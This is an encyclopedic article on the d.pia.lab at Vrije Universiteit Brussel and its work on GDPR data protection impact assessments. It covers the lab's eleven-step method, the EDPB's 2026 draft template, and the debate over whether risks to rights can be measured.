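# The d.pia.lab at Vrije Universiteit Brussel and its work on impact assessment

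## The laboratory and the legal duty it studies

The Brussels Laboratory for Data Protection & Privacy Impact Assessments, or d.pia.lab, is a research unit at Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), a Dutch-speaking university in Belgium. Its members study impact assessment, in which an organisation makes a structured evaluation of a project's likely consequences for matters society cares about before the project starts. They focus mainly on privacy and personal data. The lab describes its tasks as research, training and policy advice. Its core expertise is legal, but it also draws on ethics, philosophy, surveillance studies and the social study of science and technology. It has existed since November 2015 and is part of the Research Group on Law, Science, Technology & Society (LSTS) in the university's Faculty of Law and Criminology.

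The laboratory's research ranges from legal theory to manuals. d.pia.lab's *VUB publication and research output database (PURE)* lists a 260-page book from 2021 on assessing border control technologies, which includes a report template and an inventory of ways to involve stakeholders, and a 93-page guide from 2020 for the Belgian telecommunications sector. Three short policy briefs, published between 2017 and 2020, provide a common framework for the rest. d.pia.lab (2020) called this work an "architecture" for impact assessment, and by then the briefs were available in French, German, Portuguese, Catalan and Greek. The laboratory's policy advice includes submissions to public consultations, including one on a draft report template from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that brings together national data protection authorities. d.pia.lab's *The Programme* describes a visiting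 scholars scheme that has hosted academics, practitioners and activists since January 2018.

### From environmental statements to data protection

Impact assessment started as a tool of environmental policy. According to *General information*, an overview from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), it was first institutionalised by the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. In an impact assessment, whoever wants to build a dam or a motorway works out how it will affect the surroundings, while there is still time to change or drop the plan.

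In *Privacy impact assessment*, Clarke (2009) described the privacy impact assessment (PIA) as a systematic way of evaluating how a planned project or system may affect privacy, and found that it became more common from the mid-1990s. Roger Clarke, a consultant in Canberra, traced the concept to two earlier practices, the environmental impact statement and technology assessment. He says the US Congress practised the latter through its Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995.

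In *The data protection impact assessment or rather the privacy impact assessment* (2023), Yves Poullet, an emeritus law professor at Namur, dates the beginning earlier, to the US Privacy Act of 1974. The Act required only federal agencies to report on risks when they created, changed or shared collections of personal data. The E-Government Act of 2002 then required agencies to conduct PIAs of their information systems and publish them, with exceptions for trade secrets and classified information. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Clarke traces the concept and the term "PIA", while Poullet traces the legal duty. Companies meanwhile adopted PIAs through codes of conduct. Poullet connects this to accountability, the principle that an organisation must comply with data protection rules and be able to show that it does.

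The EU turned this often voluntary practice into a general legal duty with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in 2016 and which has applied since May 2018. Article 35 requires both public bodies and private companies to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

### What Article 35 requires

The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller may give the assessment to an in-house or hired assessor, but it remains legally responsible. The assessment must be done before the processing starts, and is required only if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. To judge this, the controller considers the nature, scope, context and purposes of the planned processing, and particularly any use of new technologies.

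The text as adopted names three cases in which the duty always applies:

- automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects;
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data about criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public.

National data protection authorities, the public bodies that supervise compliance, add lists of their own. The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that preceded the EDPB, covered other cases in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). According to Poullet's summary, the guidelines offer nine criteria, and a project that meets two of them should count as high-risk. Neither the lists nor the criteria are exhaustive, which Poullet thinks may leave controllers unsure whether the duty covers them.

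Suppose a railway company wants cameras that follow passengers through a large station. Its DPIA needs at least four things. First, the assessor describes the system and its purposes, including what the cameras record, where the recordings go and who sees them. Second, the assessor considers necessity and proportionality: whether the company has to follow individuals to manage crowding or could simply count heads, and whether the gain is worth the intrusion. Third, the assessor examines the risks to the rights and freedoms of the data subjects, the people in the recordings. For instance, the police might later want the footage to identify people on their way to a demonstration. Fourth, the company sets out its measures against those risks, such as deleting the footage within the hour, and how it will demonstrate compliance.

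Necessity and risk are separate tests. Cameras with excellent security, for example, may pose little risk and still be unnecessary. The risk test also covers more than data protection. Processing personal data triggers the duty, but the assessor must then consider risks to rights and freedoms generally, including discrimination and a chilling effect on protest as well as data leaks. Under the GDPR, the assessor judges such a "risk to a right" by its likelihood and severity. The laboratory has spent years studying whether anyone can do so reliably.

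Article 35 sets few procedural rules. The controller must involve its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". It must later check whether practice still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. The law also prescribes what the assessment must contain, but otherwise leaves the controller to decide how to produce it.

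In difficult cases, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The article awkwardly refers to processing that would be high-risk if the controller did nothing to reduce the danger, which, read literally, describes nearly every project that needs a DPIA. Recital 84 of the GDPR points to a narrower reading, in which the controller must consult only if the residual risk, the risk that remains after appropriate protective measures, is high. The controller makes that judgement about its own project, and Poullet reasonably fears that controllers will read the condition narrowly and keep the authority out.

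### The PIAF project and the founding of the laboratory

People at VUB were working on impact assessment before the GDPR existed. In January 2011 the university began a 22-month project, the Privacy Impact Assessment Framework (PIAF), with the firm Trilateral Research & Consulting and the campaign group Privacy International. The EU co-funded it, and the VUB law professor Paul De Hert co-ordinated it. The partners first looked at countries with longer experience of privacy impact assessments (PIAs). The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *New report identifies benefits for organisations of an “optimised” privacy impact assessment* (2011) describes two ideas from that review. One was to follow Canada and the US in tying PIAs to budget submissions, so that a department asking for money has to show its assessment. The other was a central registry where project managers and assessors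 could learn from earlier PIAs.

The project ended with a 34-page report to the European Commission's justice department. *Recommendations for a privacy impact assessment framework for the European Union* (De Hert, Kloza and Wright, 2012) contains one set of recommendations for policy-makers and another for assessors. The PIAF consortium (2012) published the main points, most of which went further than what the GDPR later required.

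| Matter | PIAF recommendations (2012) | GDPR (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A likely risk to privacy and personal data | A likely high risk to rights and freedoms |
| Subject | All types of privacy | Processing of personal data |
| People affected | Identify, inform and consult stakeholders, including the public where applicable | Seek data subjects' views "where appropriate" |
| Publication | Generally yes, with a summary or redacted version for genuine secrets | No duty to publish |
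| Outside check | External review or audit | Consultation of the authority if a high risk remains |
| Duration | The whole life of the project | Before processing, with review when the risk changes |

The dates suggest that PIAF was not the source of the legal duty. Wright (2012) traces the Commission's announcement of its intentions to a communication of 4 November 2010, two months before PIAF began. The Commission published its draft regulation, with a DPIA duty in Article 33, in January 2012, eleven months before PIAF's final recommendations. PIAF may have affected details during the four years of negotiation that followed. The partners did present their first report to data protection authorities and Commission officials in Brussels in 2011, but that is not evidence that PIAF influenced the regulation.

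The path from PIAF to the laboratory is better documented, because the same people worked on both. Dariusz Kloza joined LSTS in 2011 and worked on PIAF. d.pia.lab lists his 2013 paper on what privacy governance could learn from "environmental democracy", a 2014 paper on PIAs and procedural justice, and a 2015 chapter on smart electricity grids with De Hert and Niels van Dijk. In November 2015, five months before the EU adopted the GDPR, Kloza co-founded the d.pia.lab. He stayed at LSTS until 2021, according to the author note in *What could possibly go wrong?*, his later article on risks to rights. He is now a legal consultant at the Brussels law firm Van Bael & Bellis and a senior researcher at UCLouvain Saint-Louis, according to the firm's profile, *Dariusz Kloza*.

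Van Dijk directs d.pia.lab, which used that title when van Dijk signed an academics' letter calling for a fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI regulation. Maciej Otmianowski has written with van Dijk and Kjetil Rommetveit on privacy design and digital responses to the pandemic. De Hert, a senior colleague, co-ordinated PIAF, co-wrote its recommendations and was one of two supervisors of Kloza's doctoral thesis. According to Privacy Salon's *Our Board*, De Hert also co-directs LSTS.

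### Kloza's thesis and the environmental precedent

VUB awarded Kloza the doctorate on 11 December 2019, with Paul De Hert and J. Peter Burgess as supervisors. *The concept of impact assessment in European privacy and personal data protection*, his thesis, arranges its seven chapters by the "seven circumstances" of classical rhetoric (who, what, why, when and so on). The first six treat PIA as a practice: what it is, how it compares with other tools for protecting privacy, who uses it, why it emerged, how it developed, and which conditions, principles and method should govern it. The last chapter turns to the DPIA as a legal obligation and identifies elements that a court may need to interpret authoritatively, such as public participation and the concept of a risk to a right.

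He then considers whether solutions from European environmental law could be adapted to privacy and data protection. That field is an obvious place to look because environmental lawyers have argued for decades about when an assessment is due and who gets a say in it. EU law gives the public a right to comment on a developer's environmental report, whereas Article 35 requires controllers to seek the views of data subjects only "where appropriate".

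An environmental assessment, however, normally feeds into a permit procedure, so the public can try to persuade an authority that has yet to decide. Most DPIAs lead to no permit. The controller assesses its own project and then goes ahead, so public comment would reach only the organisation that wants to proceed. The people affected are also harder to find, because people in a database, unlike a motorway's neighbours, may have nothing else in common. These differences do not rule out borrowing from environmental law, but they suggest that participation rights would achieve less than they do in a planning dispute unless the law also gave someone outside the controller a decision to make.

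### Policy Brief 1/2017

The laboratory's first policy brief, the four-page *Data protection impact assessments in the European Union*, came out on 18 May 2017, a year before the GDPR began to apply and while the EU was still preparing guidelines. Kloza, van Dijk and colleagues (2017) wrote it mainly for policy-makers in the EU institutions and member states, to repair what they saw as weak points in the new duty.

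They began with the general history, merits and drawbacks of impact assessment. From this they drafted a best practice for impact assessment in any field, then compared the DPIA with it. They therefore judged the GDPR by a standard from outside data protection law, which lets a reader see shortcomings that a commentary on Article 35 alone would miss. Their verdict also depends on that standard, which they drafted themselves. Where the GDPR falls short of it, one can conclude either that the law is weak or that the standard is too demanding.

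Three recommendations followed. They suggest the authors thought that the duty covered too little, that there was no method for carrying it out, and that there was nowhere to get help with it.

The structure of Article 35 provides a good argument for the recommendation to widen the duty. A controller has to decide whether the risk is high before it has done the assessment, so one that underestimates the risk at the outset never does the assessment. The arguments against widening are the burden of assessing every customer list and newsletter, and the likelihood that people who must fill in forms for trivial projects will fill them in badly for serious ones too. The EU has not followed the recommendation in the GDPR, and in 2023 Poullet still described a duty for high-risk processing only. The Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, Convention 108+, is broader. It calls for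 an examination of the likely impact of any intended processing, without a risk threshold, but does not specify how to carry one out. The AI Act of 2024 has since added a separate fundamental rights impact assessment for certain users of high-risk AI systems, but that is a new duty under another law.

Many assessment methods have appeared, some from the laboratory itself. It published a method in 2019 and a report template in 2020. In *Data protection impact assessment in the European Union*, Kloza, Calvi and colleagues (2020) expressly base the template on the 2017 framework and the 2019 method. Authorities have also produced aids. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has replaced a DPIA application from 2020 with a new one that leads organisations through predefined questions. The Belgian authority issued version 4.0 of its DPIA guide in April 2021, according to Mondaq's *Belgium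 privacy impact assessment guidance note*. A Catalan translation of the laboratory's work exists, but it does not show that the laboratory influenced APDCAT's tool. Any authority had reason enough to write guidance without the laboratory's four-page brief, because the new legal duty included so little procedure.

The proposal to set up reference centres at data protection authorities has made the least progress. Like the PIAF registry, these centres would let assessors learn from experience other than their own. The Catalan application and the Belgian guide meet part of that need, but a controller can download either one without speaking to anyone who has seen many DPIAs. A reference centre would presumably offer that contact.

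## The eleven-step method and the EU's official template

Widening the duty would require new legislation and reference centres would require public money, but the laboratory could supply the missing method itself, and did so in two further policy briefs. Kloza, van Dijk and five colleagues published Policy Brief 1/2019 in November 2019. According to FRC, a VUB research group whose member Sergi Vazquez Maymir co-wrote the brief, the authors first proposed a generic method for impact assessment that others could adapt to fields such as the environment, technology development or regulation. They then used it, together with their reading of the GDPR, to lay the foundations of a method for DPIAs.

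Policy Brief 1/2020 turned that method into a form. Kloza and colleagues define a framework as the conditions and principles for a good assessment, and a method as the sequence of steps that puts them into practice. A template is the form that assessors fill in as they follow the steps, and the completed form is their report. Kloza and colleagues compared existing DPIA templates and found that many were unclear, incomplete or not detailed enough to be very useful. They then slightly revised the generic method of 2019 and adapted it to the requirements of Articles 35 and 36. They expected few organisations to use the resulting template unchanged and most to cut it down to suit their own country or industry.

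The method is broader than the law, so it keeps some elements that the law does not expressly require. These are labelled "EXTRA". An asterisk on the titles of four steps (scoping, planning, quality control and documentation) appears to mark whole steps that the law does not expressly require. The marks make the legal minimum clear to controllers, but they also make the rest easy to skip.

### The steps before the appraisal

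The method has eleven steps. Assessors take Steps 1 to 6 roughly in order, though much of the first three can run in parallel. Steps 7 and 8 follow only under certain conditions, and Steps A to C continue throughout. Suppose, for example, that a city plans to use software that flags benefit claims for fraud checks.

Step 1 is screening. The assessors describe the plan in about a page and compare it with two sets of criteria. The first restates the GDPR's triggers for a DPIA, and the second lists exemptions, which take precedence. For example, the data protection authority may have exempted that kind of processing, or an earlier assessment may already have covered it. The city's software evaluates people automatically, and they may lose their income as a result, so the city almost certainly needs a DPIA.

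If the assessors conclude that no DPIA is due, they write a "statement of no significant impact" with their reasons. This is one of the more valuable extras, because a controller that has underestimated the risk at least leaves a record that someone can later challenge.

In Step 2, scoping, the assessors decide which rights the plan could affect, which laws apply to it, whom to consult and which techniques to use. The city would consult claimants, welfare advisers and its own caseworkers. The form's printed list of rights follows Recital 4 of the GDPR and includes private life, free expression and a fair trial. It omits non-discrimination, which is probably the first thing a welfare adviser would raise about fraud software, so the assessors would have to add it in a blank row.

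Step 3 is planning. The controller sets the budget and deadlines, chooses the assessors and guarantees their professional independence. It also defines the scales for likelihood and severity and decides how much risk it will accept. The city rates both from 1 to 4 and accepts risk scores up to 6.

Step 4 expands the one-page description into a full description of the data, purposes, infrastructure, suppliers and data flows. As an EXTRA, the assessors list benefits and drawbacks separately for individuals, the controller and society. In the city's case, these lists would show fairly quickly that the city gets the savings while claimants bear the false alarms.

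### Appraisal and recommendations

Step 5 contains the two tests that Article 35 requires, one of necessity and proportionality and one of risk. The authors say there are many methods for testing risk but few for testing necessity and proportionality in data protection. They propose two levels for the necessity and proportionality test.

At level 1, the assessors check every processing operation against the GDPR's own principles. They ask whether there is a legal basis and whether the controller collects only the data it needs for the purpose, keeps them accurate and deletes them in time. The city would fill in one table for matching benefit records with other databases and another for scoring the claims. If the software uses claimants' nationality but would work as well without it, the scoring fails on data minimisation.

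Level 2 is an EXTRA. It uses the conditions under which Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a limit on a right. The form turns them into six questions, shown here with the city's version of each:

| Criterion | Question for the city |
|---|---|
| Legality | Does a clear and accessible law allow this use of claimants' data? |
| Essence | Can claimants still exercise their rights at all? |
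| Legitimacy | Is preventing benefit fraud a legitimate aim? |
| Suitability | Can the software actually find fraud? |
| Necessity | Does the city need it, or would random checks do as well? |
| Balancing | Does the gain justify the intrusion on everyone who claims? |

The authors made this level voluntary because they assume that processing which follows the GDPR normally respects the Charter too. They allow for exceptions, such as a national exemption from the GDPR that itself conflicts with a fundamental right. They also think the broader test may suit only some controllers, such as those carrying out a task in the public interest.

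That seems too generous to controllers. Level 1 largely takes the purpose as given, so a city that stops there can show that its software uses no more data than necessary without asking whether the city needs the software. Article 35 already requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality, so at least the last two questions in the table look more like a legal duty than an extra. The brief is also a little untidy here, because its explanatory text puts the search for the least intrusive option under balancing, while lawyers usually treat it as part of necessity.

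The risk test is simpler to state. A risk, in the brief, is a harmful consequence of the processing that may or may not occur, and the harm is physical, material or non-material damage to people, not just to the controller. The assessors identify each risk, estimate its likelihood (L) and severity (S), and combine them:

R = L × S

They then compare R with the limit from Step 3. Likelihood can be a probability between 0 and 1 or a level on a descriptive scale such as negligible, low, medium and high. Kloza and colleagues think descriptive levels suit risks to rights, while numbers suit data security. The laboratory's later research examines whether it makes sense to multiply such levels.

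In the city's case, the worst risk is wrongly suspending someone's benefit. The assessors rate this as fairly likely (3) and give it the highest severity (4), because the person may be unable to pay the rent. The score is 3 × 4 = 12, twice the limit.

In Step 6 the assessors recommend measures against each problem. A measure can lower a risk's likelihood, its severity or both. Here they recommend that a caseworker review every flag before the city stops a payment. This lowers the likelihood to 2, but the severity stays at 4 because the review does not lessen the harm to someone who still loses the benefit. The residual risk is 2 × 4 = 8, still above 6, so the city must consult the data protection authority if it wants to go ahead with this plan.

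The city could also change the plan again and keep paying until the fraud check was over. The assessors might then lower the severity to 3, which would bring the score to 6.

The assessors end with an overall recommendation to deploy, modify or cancel the project. The controller's leadership makes the decision. If it rejects or changes any recommendation, it must explain why in writing.

### Consultation, revisiting and the ongoing steps

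Step 7 is the prior consultation. If the authority thinks the plan could infringe the GDPR, it has eight weeks to respond to the city in writing, and can extend this by six weeks in a complex case. Time spent waiting for information it has requested doesn't count. The authority can also use its ordinary powers under the GDPR, which include banning the processing.

In Step 8 the controller decides whether to repeat all or part of the assessment after the project has started. It must at least review the matter when the risk changes, for example because the city begins to use the same software for housing applications. Changes in the law and public pressure may also change the risk. A fixed review every six months or year is an EXTRA.

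Step A, stakeholder involvement, runs alongside all of this. The GDPR's duty to seek data subjects' views lies about halfway between informing people and letting them share the decision. The template goes further by having assessors record, after each phase, what they told people, what people answered, and how they used the answers or why they rejected them. Consulting claimants before the city has fixed the scope of the assessment is much more useful than showing them a finished draft.

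Step B is quality control by the controller's data protection officer, an outside auditor or the data protection authority. Step C is documentation, which assessors are supposed to do from the first day, although it comes at the end of the 2020 brief. They keep drafts as well as final versions, log their contacts with data subjects and authorities, and attach documents such as the consultation plan and the data protection officer's opinion. The brief describes it as best practice to publish at least parts of the report, leaving out legitimate secrets, and to publish a new version after each revision.

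### Can a controller set its own limit?

An obvious objection is that the city itself chose the limit of 6. Multiplying two ratings from 1 to 4 can only produce scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 or 16. If the city had raised the limit one step, to 8, the same software with the same human review would have passed, and the authority might never have heard of it. The city could also get this result without changing the limit, by convincing itself that the error, with human review, rated a 1 for likelihood.

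The brief contains safeguards. The controller has to set and justify the limit in Step 3, before anyone scores a risk, so it cannot openly fit the limit to the result. The assessors take no instructions on their findings. Stakeholders can comment on the terms of the assessment while it is in preparation, and the assessors have to explain why they reject a comment. The controller records its decisions in separate fields of the form, so a reader can see where it departed from the assessors' advice. The technique must also be replicable, so that an auditor or a judge could use it to verify the result.

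These make manipulation easier to spot if someone checks. But the controller also selects the assessors, pays them and decides whether to publish. Even an independent assessor will report a score of 8 as acceptable if the limit is 8. The data protection authority is the outside body best placed to object, but it normally hears about the project beforehand only if the controller's own scores lead to a consultation.

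The law is better than the form on this point. Article 36 refers to high risk, regardless of the limit the controller sets, so an authority that later examines the file can decide that the limit was too high. Rijo (2026) reports in *DPIA* that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and still received a fine under Article 35. A controller that skips a required DPIA, or fails to consult when it has to, can also be fined. The maximum is 10 million euros, or 2% of a company's yearly global turnover if that is more. But a fine comes too late to help the claimant whose rent money did not arrive.

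Some of this comes from the GDPR rather than the laboratory's template. As Rijo explains, the regulation replaced advance notification of regulators with self-assessment by organisations. A template cannot undo that choice, but it could explain more fully what a score of 3 or 4 means. The 2020 brief offers only sample labels for the scales and leaves the controller to define them. The laboratory recognised this gap and promised "knowledge bases" of typical risks and countermeasures as later work.

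### The EDPB's draft of 2026

The EDPB adopted its own draft template on 10 March 2026 and held a public consultation on it from 14 April to 9 June. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), organisations need not use the template and may follow any assessment method they prefer. But all national authorities will take steps to adopt it, either as their only template or as a "meta-template" with which they align their own.

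The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) opens with an overview of the project, followed by six sections: a description, a legal analysis, necessity and proportionality, risk, the involvement of interested parties, and a decision. Much of this resembles the laboratory's form, as would be expected, since both follow Article 35 and borrow from ordinary risk management. The resemblance is not evidence of copying, and the notes in the EDPB's draft and explainer refer to guidance from EU and national authorities but never to the laboratory.

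The differences are more interesting:

| Matter | Laboratory's template (2020) | EDPB draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a DPIA is due | Full screening, with a written statement if the answer is no | Tick-boxes for the reasons to do one |
| Less intrusive options and balancing | Mostly in the voluntary level 2 | Standard fields that call for evidence |
| Risk score | Likelihood × severity | Usually the same, adjusted for "modulating factors" |
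| Acceptable risk | Controller sets and justifies the limit in advance | Controller states its acceptance levels |
| People affected | Consultation reported after each phase | One section near the end |
| Controller's final decision | Justification expected | Justification optional |

The EDPB's draft is stricter on necessity than the laboratory's method. Everyone who fills it in has to consider whether the processing works, whether a less intrusive alternative exists and whether the benefits outweigh the harm, while the laboratory made much of this optional.

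The draft also separates two sources of harm that the laboratory's risk table combines. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), a companion guide, distinguishes threats that exist even when everything works as designed from those that come from errors, accidents or attacks. The first kind includes the suspicion that the city's software will cast on some honest claimants even when it works properly, and the second includes a bug that merges two people's files. The distinction is useful because organisations used to thinking about data security tend to look for hackers and faults and forget to consider the system's purpose.

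The EDPB also lets the controller set the risk limit, but warns that a very severe risk may be unacceptable however unlikely the event is. Under the city's rule, a wrongful suspension with a likelihood of 1 would score 1 × 4 = 4 and pass easily. If the city followed the EDPB's approach, it would have to consider whether a harm that severe is acceptable at all, though it could still decide that it is.

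The draft is weaker on reasons and participation. It lists four possible outcomes (rejection, consultation with the authority, approval and conditional approval), and the controller can tick any of them without explaining why. The controller must explain how it acted on its data protection officer's advice and, if it did not involve data subjects, why not. But the draft sets no fixed place for consulting people in the earlier stages, when they could still influence the questions.

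### The laboratory's submission and the complaints about complexity

Nine members and associates of the laboratory, among them Otmianowski, Calvi, Casiraghi and van Dijk, responded to the consultation. d.pia.lab welcomed a common method and the draft's focus on data subjects, and made seven recommendations:

- co-ordinate DPIAs better with other GDPR instruments and with assessments under other EU laws, including the AI Act;
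- clarify how the proportionality assessment relates to the risk assessment;
- define the key concepts in a glossary;
- give more practical criteria for severity, likelihood, acceptable risk and less intrusive alternatives;
- involve data subjects more systematically throughout;
- encourage controllers to publish the outcomes of DPIAs, and create public repositories of them;
- improve the guidance for a system that an organisation uses in several processing activities.

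The request for practical criteria directly concerns the self-set limit. The laboratory's own 2020 template also lacks such criteria. If the EDPB described, for example, what makes the loss of an income "very severe", the city could still choose its limit but would have less room to skew its scores.

The draft has a difficulty with proportionality and risk. The city lists the suspicion that falls on honest claimants as an impact of normal operation, weighs it against the benefits of the software, and later scores it as a risk. The city might find the suspicion proportionate but the score too high. The explainer lists failing "any of the required tests" as a ground for abandoning a project, which suggests that a good result on one test cannot make up for a bad result on the other. It does not explain how the same harm should count in both.

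Other respondents mainly wanted a simpler, less demanding template. The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation on its Template* (2026) sees potential for harmonisation but calls the draft overly complex, duplicative and, in several respects, more demanding than Article 35. IAB Europe's *Response to the public consultation on the EDPB DPIA Template* (2026), which represents the online advertising industry's view, also finds the draft too complex for many organisations. Both groups represent controllers that would have to complete the template, so one would expect them to object, but their objections may still be valid. The EDPB itself acknowledges "certain redundancy" between sections, which it defends as a way to ensure that controllers address each mandatory element explicitly.

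The banks' legal point also has some force against the laboratory, because Article 35 does not require publication and a public repository would go beyond it. The laboratory would presumably answer that it asks the EDPB only to encourage publication, and that the template is voluntary anyway. But the template may be less voluntary in practice. The explainer describes its contents as a minimum that controllers "should always" document, and once an authority has adopted the template as its only standard, a controller that presents something shorter will probably feel it has to explain why.

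Some changes could satisfy both camps. A glossary, clear criteria and better co-ordination with other laws would lengthen the guidance but could reduce the work, since an organisation could reuse one analysis instead of writing three. Better guidance on shared systems might spare a bank from describing the same software in ten separate DPIAs. But publication and consultation at every stage take time and expose the controller to criticism, however the form is designed. They are justified only if they improve decisions enough to be worth the trouble.

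Some respondents took positions between these. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, supported a common structure but argued that a template's value depends less on the form than on the quality of the analysis behind it. It also wanted the amount of documentation to be proportionate. TILT (2026), a law and technology institute at Tilburg University, asked for room to record legal uncertainty, which would add another field to the form. Such uncertainty can arise, for instance, where the GDPR requires a controller to keep little data while cybersecurity law requires it to keep logs. All these respondents chose to answer the consultation, and their answers show what they think of the draft rather than how most organisations carry out their DPIAs.

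The template was still a draft in September 2026, when the EDPB's consultation page, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment*, listed the laboratory among the respondents and described the final version as forthcoming. *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, a note from the Irish law firm Hayes Solicitors, described the EDPB as reviewing the submissions before adopting a final version. The EDPB encourages organisations to use the draft in the meantime.

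## Whether a risk to a right can be measured

Under both the laboratory's template and the EDPB's draft, assessors rate how likely and how severe the harm to people's rights would be. Niels van Dijk had doubts about this approach before the GDPR was law and before the laboratory existed. Gellert, Rommetveit and van Dijk (2014) raised these doubts in a conference paper on the Commission's draft regulation and returned to them in *A risk to a right?* (2016). Raphaël Gellert was then also at VUB, and Kjetil Rommetveit was at the University of Bergen.

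### Courts and risk managers

The three authors start from the view that rights and risks belong to different fields. *A Risk for a Right?*, a description of the related research project on researchportal.be, places rights with the courts and risks with risk management inside organisations. A court usually hears a case after something has happened. It decides whether someone interfered with a person's right and whether the law justified the interference. A risk manager estimates how likely and how bad future events are, and decides how much danger is tolerable. The three authors warn that joining the two could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict. The new assessment might then itself endanger the rights to privacy and data protection.

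For example, suppose the city's benefit-fraud software wrongly suspends payments to one claimant in a thousand. A risk manager can call that unlikely and accept it. A judge who hears that claimant's case has to decide whether the claimant was entitled to the money, and the other 999 have little bearing on that. Officials who get used to the risk manager's way of thinking may come to believe they can infringe a right as long as they don't do it often.

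The contrast has limits, because judges also weigh interests when they decide whether an interference was proportionate, and they sometimes consider dangers that have not materialised. The 2014 paper lists three possible relations: "risks or rights", "rights as risks" and "risks within rights". The last presumably covers judgments such as *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice held, without scoring the risk of abuse, that stored communications data need protection against it.

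The authors look to environmental governance and the courts for a better way to combine the two. They take questions from environmental governance about what kind of knowledge an assessment should use, who can take part, and which methods and principles apply. The answers affect the result. If only data scientists assess the city's software, they will probably concentrate on error rates, whereas a claimant might point out that two weeks without payment is enough to fall behind on the rent.

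Courts have other features worth borrowing. A judge has no stake in the outcome, gives reasons that a higher court can review, and hears both sides, whereas in a DPIA often nobody argues the other side.

Van Dijk nevertheless co-wrote the 2020 template, which multiplies likelihood by severity. The GDPR requires controllers to consider both, and a usable form has to include some way to do that, so his involvement is less inconsistent than it looks. The template also keeps the test of necessity and proportionality, which is closer to how a court reasons, separate from the score.

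### Finding the risks

Before anyone can rate a risk, someone has to think of it. Kloza, together with Thibaut D'hulst and Malik Aouadi of Van Bael & Bellis, published a typology for this purpose in January 2025, more than three years after leaving the laboratory. It is therefore not the laboratory's own work. The authors deliberately cover "negative consequences" in general, a wider category than risks to rights:

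| Who suffers | Kinds of consequence | Example from the city |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals (substantive) | Physical, psychological or reputational harm, financial loss, discrimination, loss of autonomy, chilling effects | A claimant cannot pay the rent |
| Individuals (formal) | Breach of data protection principles, data subjects' rights or rules on international transfers | The city keeps fraud scores for too long |
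| Society | Damage to democracy, public health, the economy or the environment | Wrongful suspensions overload the courts |
| Organisations processing the data | Civil, criminal or administrative sanctions | The city pays a fine |

Only the first two rows contain risks to rights in the GDPR's sense. The last row is useful mainly as a warning, because assessors often confuse the organisation's own risk of breaking the law with the risk to people. The paper also separates material from non-material consequences, and objective ones such as identity theft from subjective ones such as fear.

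They propose using the typology in two phases. In the first, a mixed group of assessors goes through the categories and considers what each would mean for the project. This leaves room for imagination, but the categories are general and people tend to think of whatever comes to mind most easily. In the second phase, the assessors therefore search a database of known consequences, filtering it by criteria such as the type of data, the people affected and the technology. The city would search for benefit claimants, profiling and public administration.

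Each result would be an "item card". The sample card, for abduction, comes from *Sovim*, a case about a public register of company owners. The fear was that criminals would kidnap an owner and the owner's family while they were travelling in Africa. The card lists the data that would make this possible, including names, dates of birth and addresses. Further cards could come from court decisions, organisations' own risk registers and dystopian fiction. The authors suggest that universities or EU data protection bodies run the database. It would serve much of the same purpose as the "knowledge bases" that the laboratory promised in 2020.

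The formal category preserves part of the judge's view, because a breach of someone's rights counts even if it causes no harm. But it also makes severity harder to score. If the city keeps a fraud score for a year too long and nobody looks at it, it is unclear where that breach belongs on a scale whose highest level is the loss of rent money.

The database would also help assessors more with finding risks than with measuring them. Past cases are meant to inform ratings of likelihood and severity. A collection of things that went wrong shows what can happen, but to estimate how often, an assessor would also need to know how many similar projects caused no trouble. The abduction card is even weaker evidence because it records something an owner feared.

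Recital 76 of the GDPR calls for an "objective assessment" of risk, but Kloza and his co-authors think nobody can fully achieve one, because knowledge is scarce, people differ in their attitudes to risk, and assessors are inclined to conclude that they have done enough to reduce it. They conclude that controllers have a duty to make a reasonable effort to identify risks, and should not be liable merely because they missed one.

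They also consider it a mistake to call a consequence that is certain to happen a risk. This is a reason to doubt the EDPB draft's requirement that the city score the suspicion that falls on honest claimants. Any imperfect fraud software will cast some suspicion on them, so the city learns nothing by rating how likely it is, and the question is whether the suspicion is proportionate.

*Understanding practitioner perspectives on using privacy harm categories for privacy risk assessment* reports interviews with 17 privacy practitioners, too few to show how common their views are. Some found categories of privacy harm informative, while others found them misleading or too broad. The practitioners said that harms are difficult to quantify because they depend heavily on the context and the person. The study still concludes that the categories support more justifiable decisions.

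### NOR2R and the "illusion of scientific evidence"

The laboratory's current project on the subject, NOR2R ("non-objective risk to a right"), runs from 2024 to 2027. Its central claim, according to LSTS's *NOR2R*, is that the risk-based approach can produce an "illusion of scientific evidence", which may weaken the protection of people's rights. For example, a manager may be slower to challenge a score of 8, because it looks like a measurement, than a statement that the assessors were fairly worried.

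LSTS gives two reasons for the illusion. First, experts usually assess risks behind closed doors, with tools that work badly when nobody knows how likely the consequences are or even what they might be. Second, experts are prone to cognitive biases and rely on mental shortcuts. An assessor who has just read about a benefits scandal, for example, may rate wrongful suspension as more likely than they would have a month earlier.

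Van Dijk and Kris Baetens supervise the project, and Dariusz Kużelewski leads the partner team at the University of Białystok in Poland. The Flemish and Polish national research funders pay for it. The researchers combine data protection law, criminal law and cognitive science, and look to environmental law, where a similar problem came up earlier. Their methods include legal analysis, interviews and behavioural experiments.

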